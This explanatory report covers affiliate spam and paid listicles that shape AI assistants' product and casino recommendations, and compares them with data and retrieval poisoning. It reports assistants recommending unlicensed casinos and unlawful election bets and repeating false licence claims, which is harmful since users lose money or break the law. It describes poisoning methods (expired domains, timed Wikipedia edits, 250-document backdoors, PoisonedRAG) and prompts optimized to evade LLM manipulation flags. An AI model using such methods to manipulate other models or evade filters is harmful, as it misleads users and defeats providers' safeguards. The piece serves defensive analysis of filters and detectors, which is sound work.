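The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires online platforms to label the ads they are paid to show and to give users a way to declare that a post is commercial. Neither requirement helps much with a listicle on an affiliate's own website.

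Tiemo Wölken, a German member of the European Parliament who helped shape the DSA, told Peigné and Portocarrero in March 2026 that AI-powered search was at risk of "slipping through the cracks". He argued that the EU could better use the DSA and the AI Act to make companies address the systemic risks of their models. The European Commission said it was monitoring how the systems engage with users and would assess whether to follow up.

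Will Prochaska of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, a British charity, wants a new law requiring technology platforms to check gambling operators before promoting them. This would put the duty on the companies best placed to prevent the harm, because the provider of a major assistant can check the Gambling Commission's register before its answer names a casino. The Commission can write to affiliates abroad, but they can ignore its letters.

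### Search engines' spam policies

Search engines can act without waiting for a court. On 15 May 2026 Google updated its spam policies to clarify that they also cover AI answers in Search, without adding new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google doesn't explain in the definition what counts as manipulating, so site owners have to work it out from the specific rules and examples that follow.

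The wristband reviews would break those rules, since Google treats intentionally displaying false information about a business or service as a form of fraud. The paid kettle ranking breaks the link rules if it contains paid links that pass ranking credit to the kettle maker. Links tagged "sponsored" are allowed. A paid article with no links doesn't break the link rules, even though the client may only need an assistant to mention the brand.

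Google's rule on affiliates targets pages that copy the seller's descriptions and reviews without adding anything. Its examples of good affiliate content include original reviews, rigorous testing and product comparisons. A careful, original review of Marlow Spins would meet that standard whether or not Marlow Spins had a licence.

Microsoft rewrote its Bing guidelines in February 2026 to also cover Copilot's answers. According to Search Engine Journal, the guidelines now mention GEO by name, and Microsoft advises publishers to state facts directly, keep each page to one topic, and put essential information near the top. The guidelines also include a full section against prompt injection. Sites that break them risk demotion or removal from Bing's results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*.

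Both companies make website owners responsible for following their policies, and the penalty for breaking them is lost visibility. Google's policy covers AI answers in Google Search, so it doesn't directly govern how ChatGPT uses the same page.

The new Bing guidelines also have the problem that Nestaas and colleagues described. They classify "artificially engineered language" as abuse, including content designed to trigger citations, but they also give advice meant to help pages become sources for AI answers. The kettle maker who follows that advice has designed a page to get cited, so a reviewer at Bing would have to judge the page on other grounds, such as whether it still reads naturally and whether its claims are true.

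## Affiliate spam in training data and the comparison with data poisoning

A model may also have learned the names of casinos and supplements in training. It can learn them from affiliate pages only if those pages get into its training data, and developers filter web text heavily before training on it.

### From a casino review to a training set

Suppose the listicle that ranks Marlow Spins first goes online in January. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies billions of web pages, when they assemble training data, and its next snapshot might include the listicle. The affiliate only has to leave the page open to crawlers.

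Developers often begin by discarding pages based on their web address. RefinedWeb, a dataset for training the Falcon language models, excluded pages from a list of about 4.6 million domains. Most were adult sites, but the list also had a gambling category. Such a list can block a review on a known casino site but would probably miss the same review on My Therappy, because an NHS-linked website is unlikely to be listed under gambling.

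Software then extracts the text that a visitor would read and drops most of the page's code. This usually removes the web addresses behind the links, including the affiliate's tracking link, so later filters lack the clearest sign that the review's publisher earns a commission.

Simple rules remove pages that are very short, repeat themselves or consist mostly of symbols, but a fluent listicle passes them easily. Some developers also use a classifier, a small model that scores each page for quality. For FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset from 2024, the AI company Hugging Face had a language model rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value from 0 to 5. It trained a classifier on those ratings and kept only pages that scored at least 3, which removed about 92 percent of the text. This filter would probably remove a casino ranking. It is more likely to keep an article that explains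 what ashwagandha does and recommends three brands at the end, because most of the article looks like health education.

Deduplication removes nearly identical pages. If fifty accounts publish the same ranking, it removes most of the copies, but all fifty may survive if the affiliate has a chatbot reword each one. Deduplication can even favour advertising. While building FineWeb, the larger dataset behind FineWeb-Edu, the Hugging Face team removed text from an old crawl if it also appeared in newer ones. The roughly 10 percent that remained contained more ads and keyword lists than the removed text, presumably because good pages stay online for years and so show up as duplicates, while junk pages disappear sooner. The team eventually deduplicated each crawl separately.

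These removal rates don't show how much affiliate text survives, because they don't separate commercial pages from the rest. The companies behind the largest assistants don't publish their training sets, so outsiders can't search them for affiliate text such as casino reviews.

Tang and colleagues found 466,357 paid placements in one Chinese network. If each had 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and all passed every filter, they would make up about 0.003 percent of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of FineWeb.

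Affiliate spam's small share of all training text matters less than its share of the text on a particular subject. A model continuing the phrase "the best casinos not on GamStop" relies mainly on what it learned from similar phrases, and affiliates wrote most of those. A data void on the web can therefore carry over into the training data if the filters let some of the affiliate pages through.

### Do models learn gambling marketing as "a primary dialect"?

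Paulo Dimas, who runs the Portuguese AI research centre, thinks this has already happened on a large scale. He told Peigné and Portocarrero that models take in so much of this material that they "learn the marketing language of illegal gambling as a primary dialect". His centre blames "poisoned training data" for the assistants' answers.

Large models have surely learned what casino adverts sound like, because any of them can write a convincing one on request. Dimas makes the stronger claim that this is their "primary" dialect, which would be the one they use by default when somebody asks about gambling.

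The Texas election test counts against that, because the assistants could state the betting ban when asked about the law but mostly left it out when a user wanted to bet. The models seem to have learned how both regulators and salespeople talk about gambling, and the user's question affects which they sound like. Someone looking for a fast payout may get an answer written for customers.

A direct test would ask the same model the same questions with web search on and off. The tester would use a new conversation each time, keep all other settings the same, and repeat every question many times, because answers vary. Someone who doesn't know which answers used search would then check the named casinos against the licence registers and mark any promotional wording.

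Suppose a model names an unlicensed casino in 30 of 100 answers without search and in 80 of 100 with it. The gap is 50 percentage points, give or take about 12, so search clearly makes the model name unlicensed casinos more often. The 30 answers show that the model can name one without reading a web page. But they don't show that training accounts for 30 of the 80, because with search on, the model might take every name from the pages it reads.

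A rate of zero without search would be hard to interpret too, because the model may have learned hundreds of casino names but also learned not to recommend businesses it can't look up.

The test needs two further checks. Casino names are often generic, so a model may invent one that happens to exist. Testers can estimate how often this happens by checking the model's answers for names of casinos that opened after its training data ends. They should also ask similar questions about hotels or kettles. If those answers are just as gushing, the tone may come from sales writing in general, or from training the assistant to please its users.

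Peigné and Portocarrero don't report such a test, and the published accounts of the other casino audits don't seem to include one either. The closest evidence is Tannenbaum's small study of ChatGPT, in which established brands appeared in answers to questions that never produced a citation. But search was available in that study, the brands were not casinos, and well-known firms get plenty of coverage that affiliates didn't write.

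Even a clear result with search off wouldn't show which training pages the model learned a casino's name from. The name could have come from the casino's own website or a news report about a fine. To find out, researchers would have to train two small models, one with affiliate pages and one without, and compare their answers. That is expensive, but researchers who study deliberate attacks on training data already run such experiments.

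### How attackers poison training data

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting material into training data to change how the trained model behaves. For years, researchers studied what such material could do without asking how an attacker would get it into a large dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways to get it in.

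One data poisoning attack uses expired domains. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, so everyone who used a dataset had to download the images again. If a domain on the list had expired, anyone could buy it and serve different images to later users. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, at 0.15 cents each.

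The other way uses the regular copies of Wikipedia that developers train on. The copying software goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before the software copies it. Editors may undo the change within minutes, but the copy will still contain it.

The attacker in this study needs only the published list of addresses or the copying schedule, and no inside knowledge. The researchers also checked whether anyone was already using the expired-domain attack and reported that nobody was.

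Casino affiliates buy expired domains too, usually for the inbound links. An affiliate who takes over an old charity website could unknowingly change what a dataset's users download. The result might resemble the attack, but the affiliate would only be trying to rank on Google.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset publishers attach a digital fingerprint to each item, so that users can tell if it has changed since collection. The publishers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted such checks. Fingerprints don't help filter out an ordinary casino review, because the review was already promotional when the developer collected it.

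Getting material into a dataset is useful only if a small amount can affect the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that produces normal text until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

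The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens (420,000 out of 260 billion). The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the researchers poisoned the later fine-tuning stage.

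A casino affiliate could easily afford 250 documents, which would cost about $1,700 at Clickout Media's lowest reported rate of just under $7 an article. It doesn't follow that 250 reviews could make a model recommend Marlow Spins.

The main reason is that affiliate spam competes with other documents on the same subject. In the experiment, the poisoned documents were presumably the only ones that showed the model what to write after the trigger, whereas casinos, newspapers, regulators and other affiliates have all written about fast payouts.

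An affiliate also needs almost the opposite of a backdoor, because it wants the casino's name to come up however the customer words the question. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger and found that the models mostly behaved normally, which helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

It is also unclear whether the backdoor would survive in a finished assistant, because Souly and colleagues did not test it after the further training that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. When they continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Affiliates may have an advantage here because they keep publishing, so each new crawl can collect fresh reviews.

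An older experiment that Souly and colleagues cite is closer to brand promotion. Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A rival could try this on a brand's name, or perhaps try the reverse to make a brand look good. But the examples were in the instruction data, which developers usually collect separately, so publishing a web page would not normally be enough.

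### How attackers poison retrieved pages

Retrieval poisoning means deliberately inserting material into the pages a model reads when it answers, without changing the model itself. The best-known example is PoisonedRAG, an attack on systems that look up passages in a database and write answers from them. Zhang and colleagues summarise it as showing that a few malicious texts can make such a system give the attacker's chosen answer to a specific question.

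One part of each text closely matches or repeats the question, so that the system retrieves the text. The other part leads the model to the chosen answer. In the original experiments by Zou and colleagues, adding five such texts per question to a database of millions of passages produced the chosen answer about 90 percent of the time.

Paid listicles have much the same structure, with a title that repeats a buyer's question and a ranking that puts the client first.

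The main difference is that PoisonedRAG assumes the attacker can add texts to the database, whereas an affiliate has to hope that a search engine indexes the page and ranks it well. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem in their simulated forum attacks by adding text to pages that the agents already retrieved.

| | Affiliate spam | Data poisoning | Retrieval poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it alters | Web pages, and sometimes the model | The model | What the model reads |
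| How long it lasts | Until the page leaves the index, or longer if the model learned it | Until further training removes it | Until the page leaves the index |
| Needs falsehood? | No | No | Not always |
| Trigger | None beyond a buyer's question | A secret phrase, in backdoor attacks | A target question or topic |
| What the publisher must know | What customers search for | What developers will collect | What users ask, or which pages assistants keep reading |
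| Example of cost | $7 an article, plus a website | $60 for 0.01 percent of an image dataset | $1.08 a post in the PedoSAT purchase |
| Main remedy | Source filters and licence checks | Data screening, fingerprints, retraining | Removing or discounting the page |

The costs are only examples and cover very different things, but they show that expense is unlikely to stop anyone with a casino's marketing budget.

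The remedies differ more than the table shows. A developer who screens training data for attacks can look for unusual documents, such as ordinary text that suddenly turns into gibberish. But an affiliate review looks like thousands of other reviews, so a developer who wants to remove it has to decide that casino affiliates are poor sources, even when nothing about a particular page looks wrong.

### Three pages and the word "poisoning"

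People who call affiliate spam poisoning seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. Affiliates deliberately publish pages to influence what people buy.
2. Some of those pages end up in training data or in the search results that assistants read.
3. The pages change what assistants recommend.
4. Deliberately putting material into a model's data to change its answers is poisoning.
5. Affiliate spam is therefore poisoning.

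Affiliate spam is a deliberate attempt to influence shoppers, whereas data poisoning requires a deliberate attempt to influence a model.

A 2020 review of non-GamStop casinos predates ChatGPT by two years, but a model may still have learned casino names from it, and an assistant may still retrieve it today. "Pollution" seems a better word for this than "poisoning", because nobody was attacking a model. The distinction doesn't help a person who loses money at the casino, and a developer should filter the page out either way.

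Some vendors sell listicles as a way to appear in AI answers. These listicles are different because the vendor means to influence the assistant. They fit the definition of retrieval poisoning if the assistant reads them. They fit the definition of data poisoning much less well, because vendors are selling influence over search results. Doubao cited one of the PedoSAT posts within about an hour, almost certainly by retrieving it.

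The same listicle could still end up in a training set. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, warns in Beijing Youth Daily of a "synthetic consensus". Vendors publish AI-written articles, assistants retrieve and cite them, and later models train on the results, until copies of one claim look like agreement among many sources. A vendor may benefit from this without planning it.

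The definition is also too broad, since it covers the kettle maker who reorganises an honest product page for assistants. It makes more sense to use the word only for pages that deceive the assistant about their contents or origin. That would include a paid ranking presented as independent and the reviews of the Apollo-9 wristband.

Of the three, only the hidden-trigger attack is plainly data poisoning, because the attacker chooses the documents in order to change the model and hides the effect. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment consisted of ordinary text, a trigger and random tokens, and didn't need to contain any false statements. A definition of poisoning therefore can't depend on falsehood, although falsehood can be good evidence of it.

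### The Chinese regulator's broader definition

Chinese authorities use the word "poisoning" much more broadly. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* (2026) is an English version of the internet regulator's notice about a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The notice lists three methods of "AI data poisoning": tampering with training data, forging authoritative data, and malicious marketing through GEO. Under the same heading, the regulator criticises people who sell poisoning tutorials and AI services that don't cross-check their sources or provide links to them.

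The official English summary, Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), dates the announcement to 30 April. It mentions the security of training data but not GEO.

The regulator classed malicious GEO as data poisoning in April. Tang and colleagues attribute the classification to the regulator's bulletin of 2 September, which mentions neither GEO nor data poisoning. That bulletin covers problems such as false AI-generated content, impersonation and automated fake accounts, and reports action against more than 49,000 accounts. It came out days before the bicycle brand's vendor changed the format of its articles, and it could have alarmed a vendor with many accounts. But the classification was already months old, so it doesn't explain why the vendor made the change in September.

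The regulator's July bulletin lists data poisoning among the targets of the campaign's first phase. By then, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open datasets that broke the rules. The bulletin doesn't give the number of poisoning cases or indicate whether the nine datasets had been poisoned. According to the bulletin, DeepSeek now screens for anomalies when it collects and prepares data. This defends against tampering with training data but has no obvious effect on a paid listicle that an assistant retrieves from the web.

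In one warning, China's Ministry of State Security defines data poisoning as adding malicious material to a model's training data, but its description also covers generative engine optimization (GEO) vendors whose false articles reach models both in training and through retrieval. The ministry classes hidden triggers separately, as "model poisoning", and describes attackers planting them through fine-tuning, plug-ins or altered interfaces. Souly and colleagues planted hidden triggers through training data alone, so the ministry's two categories overlap.

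In everyday Chinese usage, "poisoning" is broader still. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes it as "flooding the internet with false information to manufacture consensus", and distinguishes this from a benign form of GEO. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that the only test is whether the content contains false information, including false praise. That test is workable for advertising law, but as a technical definition it would exclude the hidden-trigger documents, which are undisputed examples of poisoning.

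Lian argues against grouping all of this together. He separates problems that arise during training from those that arise when the model retrieves material for an answer. He compares the second kind to giving the model a doctored reference library, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Developers can use the distinction to decide whether to fix the index or the model.

Li and colleagues, who developed a defence called GEO Defender, reject the comparison with poisoning for a different reason. They point out that a page rewritten by GEO methods need not contain false statements or hidden instructions. It can keep every fact from the original and change only the style, so that models are more likely to use the page. Defences against poisoning usually look for falsehoods, planted commands or a preset answer, so they have nothing to detect in such a page.

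Their argument works for rewritten pages but not for the whole GEO trade. The wristband reviews were entirely false, and a fact-check could have caught them. The regulator's label fits those reviews reasonably well, at least in the loose sense of poisoning what an assistant reads, but it fits a truthful paid ranking badly. The English text of the notice doesn't define "malicious" GEO marketing, so a vendor who ranks a real bicycle brand first and gets every fact right can't tell from it whether the regulator would apply the label to the article.

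## Methods for filtering out promotional sources

An assistant's provider can keep a paid ranking out of an answer without deciding whether the ranking counts as poisoning. The provider can filter training data long before anyone asks a question, or filter retrieved pages while the assistant is answering. A filter on retrieved pages can screen them by source, wording, or the publisher's connections to other pages in the results. The provider can also check the draft answer, for example by looking up every casino it names.

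All of these filters can let promotion through. They also block honest pages more often than their detection rates suggest.

### Why half of the flagged pages can be innocent

Suppose 5 percent of the pages an assistant retrieves are promotional, and a filter catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the non-promotional pages. Out of 10,000 pages, 500 are promotional, and the filter flags 450 of those. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 non-promotional pages, so 51 percent of the 925 flagged pages are flagged by mistake.

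innocent share = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

Here p is the promotional share of all pages, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. If half the pages are promotional, as they might be for a question about casinos outside GamStop, only about 5 percent of the flagged pages are not promotional. The same filter's flags are therefore much more reliable in a data void, though the filter may leave the assistant with very few pages to use.

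The damage from a false alarm depends on what the provider does with flagged pages. Dropping one legitimate page out of ten rarely ruins an answer, but removing a small shop from the index could put it out of business. A filter with these error rates is accurate enough to rank pages lower, but not to accuse anyone of spam.

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) found a similar flag rate in real search results. In *GEO-Flag*, they trained a detector to recognise pages optimized for AI search and ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had retrieved for 1,000 real queries. The detector flagged 898 pages, or 8.90 percent. They report this as the estimated share of optimized pages, though they note that the detector makes errors.

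The hypothetical filter above would flag 9.25 percent of pages. If the real detector had the same error rates, a flag rate of 8.90 percent would mean only about 4.6 percent of the pages were optimized, and more than half of the 898 flagged pages would be false positives.

Detectors' error rates vary with whether a human or an AI wrote the page. Detectors tend to confuse pages optimized for AI search with pages that a chatbot simply wrote. One of the best existing methods, which looks at words and word pairs, had false-alarm rates that differed by 56 percentage points between AI-written and human-written pages. Chu and colleagues reduced this problem by training on pairs of texts. The detector's score had to rise when someone optimized a page and stay the same when an AI only polished the language. For their main model, the gap shrank from 26 points to 11.

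A gap of 11 points means the detector still wrongly flags at least 11 percent of one group, presumably the AI-written pages. The detector flagged 7.02 percent of pages last modified in 2024 and 16.36 percent of those last modified in 2026. Optimization has probably grown, but so has AI writing, and false alarms could explain part of the rise.

### Blocking whole sites

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of sites that the assistant never reads. It stops all promotion from those sites, however well written, but it can't stop a casino list on a site that nobody has thought to block, such as the hijacked My Therappy. A reputation score for each site has the same weakness, because publishers buy old sites and newspaper sections for their reputations.

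Blocking forums is harder to justify, because they also contain advice from people with no financial interest. To measure what would be lost, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the simulated forum attacks, blocked eight platforms with user-generated content and had the research agent Co-STORM answer their 176 questions again. The number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5, of which 2.1 came from those platforms, to 10.2, and it didn't search for replacements.

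A language model scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. A separate measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

Zhang and colleagues distrust both measures behind this apparently favorable trade-off. They think the quality score mainly reflects how well the underlying model writes, which blocking doesn't change. A report on broadband contracts can lose a customer's account of how she got out of hers and still read just as well. The variety score doesn't fully capture the difference between such first-hand accounts and official pages.

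The paper's abstract states that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 doesn't support a claim that strong. How much blocking harms the reports is still unknown. Researchers could find out by asking people who know the subject which useful facts had disappeared.

In the meantime, a provider could block forums only for some subjects. A planted comment about an unproven peptide can harm someone's health, and the forum's honest members may not know whether the peptide works either. Forums could stay available for restaurant questions, where local knowledge is very useful and a bad recommendation only spoils a meal.

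Martinez points out that filters also affect competition. A strict filter against promotion may penalise small publishers that legitimately describe their own products, while a lax one favours companies that can publish in bulk. He recommends judging a filter by its false alarms and the variety of sources it leaves, as well as the attacks it stops.

### Checking the casino's licence

For casinos, a provider doesn't need to judge the page at all, because regulators keep registers of licensed operators. The assistant could check a draft answer in four steps:

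1. Work out which country the user is in.
2. Find the web address of each casino in the draft.
3. Look up the address in that country's register.
4. Remove any casino that isn't listed, and tell the user why.

This check is applied to the answer, so it works whether the casino's name came from an affiliate, a planted comment or the model's training. It also catches false claims that a casino is licensed, like those in the Dutch study that Evans reported. The assistants could have checked the same register the researchers used.

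The check works well for the GamStop question because a search for licensed British casinos outside the scheme finds none, so the assistant has nothing to recommend.

Checking casinos against a register of licensed operators can fail if the assistant has an old copy of the register or mistakes the user's country, especially if the user hides their location. The assistant should match web addresses rather than brand names, because an unlicensed site can copy a licensed casino's name. But most matching errors would only leave a licensed casino out of the answer, which does little harm.

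Checking a register isn't enough where the law bans the activity itself. The election-betting platforms in the Texas test operate under federal regulation, so an assistant could find them registered and still send a Texan to place an unlawful bet. According to Prem and Kshirsagar, Texas is one of 32 states where betting on elections is illegal. A provider could keep a table of these state laws, or have the model check the law before it answers. The assistants in the Texas test could already state the ban when asked, so they had most of the information this check needs.

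A Texas law passed in 2025 also gives providers a legal reason to filter out promotional sources. It forbids anyone to deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to commit a crime. Prem and Kshirsagar say the crucial question is what counts as an intentional aim. A provider that has read their results and changes nothing might find it harder to argue that the next such answer was unintentional.

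No comparable register shows which supplements work, so for those products the assistant has to judge the pages themselves.

### Promotional text is too fluent for perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one word or part of a word at a time and gives each a probability based on what came before:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)]

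N is the number of words or parts of words. If the model gives each one a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores very high.

Perplexity filters can help against attacks that add odd symbols or random words to a page. In the comparison by Nimase and colleagues, the three methods that used the ranking model's internal parameters produced text with 1.6 to 9 times the perplexity of the original, but they barely moved products up the list. The more effective methods produced text that was easier to predict than the original, so a perplexity filter would let it through.

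Zhang and colleagues compared 300 ordinary excerpts from forum posts with 300 of similar length that contained their planted promotion. On a measure based on the model GPT-2, where lower scores mean more fluent text, the ordinary excerpts averaged 3.51 and the promotional ones 3.29. A filter that removed the least fluent posts would therefore tend to remove more ordinary posts than promotional ones.

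Reversing the filter to remove suspiciously fluent text wouldn't help much, because it would also catch many people who simply write well. The researchers evaluated three fluency measures using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen promotional excerpt scores as more fluent than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The three measures scored 0.675, 0.650 and 0.615.

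Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect the promotion in the finished reports. Reports with a planted recommendation resembled clean reports on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions about the same topic resembled each other. This is unsurprising because the planted text usually changed only a sentence or two. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Even if the method worked, it would be difficult to use because a provider has no clean report for comparison.

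### What language-model judges catch

A language model can process meaning, so it can detect a sales pitch even when the text is fluent. Nimase and colleagues used a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, to judge whether each product description contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. On average, the model distinguished effective rewrites from originals well, with an AUROC of 0.98 for rewrites that added quotations.

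A working filter also needs a threshold, and the judge did much worse at a realistic one. The researchers set the threshold so that the judge flagged 6 percent of unedited descriptions. They added a second filter that searched for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice", and it also flagged 6 percent of the unedited descriptions. The table shows the results for six methods, with gains in rank on the researchers' 0-to-1 scale.

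| Method | Judge flags | Word filter flags | Gain before filtering | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding quotations | 76% | 40% | 0.105 | 0.007 |
| Adding statistics | 74% | 19% | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Combining all styles | 31% | 74% | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| Summary written for an AI reader | 18% | 39% | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Authoritative tone | 10% | 31% | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| Trial and error on the ranking model | 22% | 43% | 0.177 | 0.081 |

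The two filters catch different texts, so using both helps a lot, but together they flag about 10 percent of the originals. Even then, descriptions rewritten in an authoritative tone keep half of their gain. The judge alone hardly affects these rewrites, because it flags 10 percent of them and 6 percent of the originals. If 5 percent of all descriptions were rewritten this way, 92 percent of those the judge flagged would be originals.

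The threshold also has to suit the catalogue. When Nimase and colleagues chose one that flagged 5 percent of the originals in four datasets, it flagged 43 percent of the 30 originals in a fifth dataset. A provider that tuned its judge on one type of product could wrongly flag nearly half the descriptions of another. The detection rates may also be optimistic, because none of the methods was designed to evade the judge.

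More specific questions may work better. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu (2026) has a model score five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons with rivals, and stories meant to sell. Yu tested this on 1,152 texts from CORE, the method that added imitation reviews or reasoning to the last product in a list. The model caught 96.2 percent of the reviews and 89.6 percent of the reasoning texts, and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of honest items. At those rates, if 5 percent of items contained such text, only about a fifth of the flagged items would be honest.

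Yu also compared the judge with simpler defences that paraphrase or shorten every description. On a subset of 120 queries, these defences blocked about as many attacks but pushed 4.0 to 4.5 percent of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6 percent for the judge. This is a convincing reason to find the suspicious text before changing anything. It is less clear how the judge would treat affiliate pages. Paid and unpaid listicles both must compare rivals, so a filter that penalises comparisons could also flag honest reviews.

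Judges also cost money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that screening every forum excerpt would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls their agents make, and screening every page would add 33 to 61 percent. A smaller classifier would be cheaper to run, but nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine comments to train it on, and promoters would keep changing their methods.

### A warning in the prompt

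A provider can also instruct the answering model to watch for manipulation, which needs no extra model. E-GEO, a study of shopping assistants, added an instruction to penalize manipulative listings and name them in a list of "questionable products". It then rewrote product listings with 14 dishonest techniques, including commands to rank the product first, made-up reviews and fake awards. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged most of the attacks, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama flagged fewer. Across all five models, listings that rose further in the ranking tended to be flagged less often.

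The researchers also used an optimizer to revise some of the rewriting prompts over six rounds, so that listings would rank well without being flagged. One prompt originally included instructions to use extreme superlatives and guarantees. All five models flagged every listing written with it, and GPT-5 moved the products down by 4.14 places on average. After the revisions, every model flagged fewer than 8 percent of the listings, and GPT-5 moved the products up by 0.52 places.

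Bagga and colleagues interpret this as good news. The revised prompts specified a "neutral and trustworthy tone" and careful, factual prose, so sellers who want to avoid the flag may have to write better listings. That is plausible for a toaster whose specifications are on the page. But the results could also mean that the models mostly flag text that sounds manipulative, which would be less encouraging. An affiliate can describe an unlicensed casino in a neutral and trustworthy tone, and the warning gives the model no way to identify who paid for the description.

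The instruction was deliberately minimal. Bagga and colleagues call it a baseline and expect real shopping agents to have better defences.

### GEO Defender, step by step

Li and colleagues designed GEO Defender for pages whose style has been rewritten without changing their facts. It has two parts, a reranker that moves these pages down the list and a set of written rules for the model that generates the answer.

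The researchers train the reranker on an ordinary page, a version of it rewritten for AI search, and another relevant page that nobody rewrote. They train it to rank both the original and the other page above the rewritten version. The comparison with the other page stops the reranker from merely memorising differences between particular pages and their rewrites.

The researchers keep an existing small reranker frozen and train an add-on that adjusts its scores. The scores s(d) become probabilities that add up to 1 across the candidate pages:

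p(d) = exp[s(d)] / Σ exp[s(d′)]

The add-on's effect on a page is the change in the logarithm of its probability:

r(d) = log[p_new(d) / p_old(d)]

For each preference, training minimises this loss:

L(preferred, rewritten) = −log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rewritten)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred page's score rises relative to the rewritten page's score.

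Suppose the frozen reranker gives the rewritten page a score of 2 and the original a score of 1. After some training, the reranker being trained gives them 0 and 1. The rewritten page was one point ahead and is now one point behind, so r(preferred) − r(rewritten) is 2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598.

The full objective combines both preferences with a third term:

total = 1.10 × L(original, rewritten) + 0.90 × L(other, rewritten) + 0.15 × [r(original) − r(other)]²

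The reranker could satisfy both preferences by giving one honest page a huge boost and hardly changing the other. The squared term discourages this, so the two honest pages keep roughly the same order.

The reranker passes the best five of ten pages to the answering model. Some rewritten pages still get through, so the model also receives a library of written rules. Each rule describes warning signs, signs that a page is legitimate, and when the rule applies. The model uses the rules to decide whether to rely on a page, keep it as a fallback, or ignore it.

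Li and colleagues build the library by trial and error. A model answers practice questions, and a second model compares the answers that avoided the rewritten page with those that used it or threw out too many honest pages, then proposes changes to the rules. The answering model needs no retraining, so the method works with commercial models whose parameters are secret. The process used only 36 practice examples.

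### How well GEO Defender works

The researchers tested GEO Defender on 616 examples, each with nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. They used seven rewriting methods, including four not used in training. The attack success rate is the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source, averaged over five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Defence | Attack success | Use of honest pages, compared with a clean run |
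|---|---|---|
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

The perplexity filter had almost no effect, as expected for fluent text. The fixed warning helped most with GPT-5.5, but partly because it made the model use fewer sources of any kind.

GEO Defender's 94.12 percent for honest sources kept is an average across five models. Claude and GLM-5.2 raised it by using more honest material than in the clean run, at 105 and 104 percent. The other three models were at about 87 percent, close to the average without any defence. Some loss is unavoidable in this test because one of the ten honest pages was turned into the attack page.

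The researchers also tested each part separately on GPT-5.5. The reranker alone cut attack success from 45.45 to 10.06 percent and kept honest use at 98.79 percent. Adding the rules halved attack success to 5.03 percent but lowered honest use to 86.68 percent. A provider worried about false alarms might reasonably use only the reranker.

The success rate also counts answers that would have used the page without the rewrite. Half of the ten pages reach the model, so an ordinary page has an even chance of reaching it. A rate of 6.20 percent suggests that GEO Defender almost always excludes the rewritten page, which goes beyond cancelling the advantage of rewriting. That seems harsh on the kettle maker who only reorganised a truthful page.

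The test also differs greatly from the GamStop question. It includes nine ordinary pages, so the reranker always has better pages to rank above the promotional one. If eight of the ten pages come from affiliates, at least three of the five that reach the model must be affiliate pages. Affiliates also write many of their pages as promotion from the start, so the reranker has no plainer original to rank above them.

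### Counting linked pages as one source

Filters that examine pages one at a time can't detect when the same business published several of them. GEOHunter, in which Tang and colleagues mapped the Chinese network of paid articles, recommends that assistants treat pages from linked accounts as one source. Before writing an answer, the assistant would merge copies and pages with near-identical titles, even when they appear on different sites.

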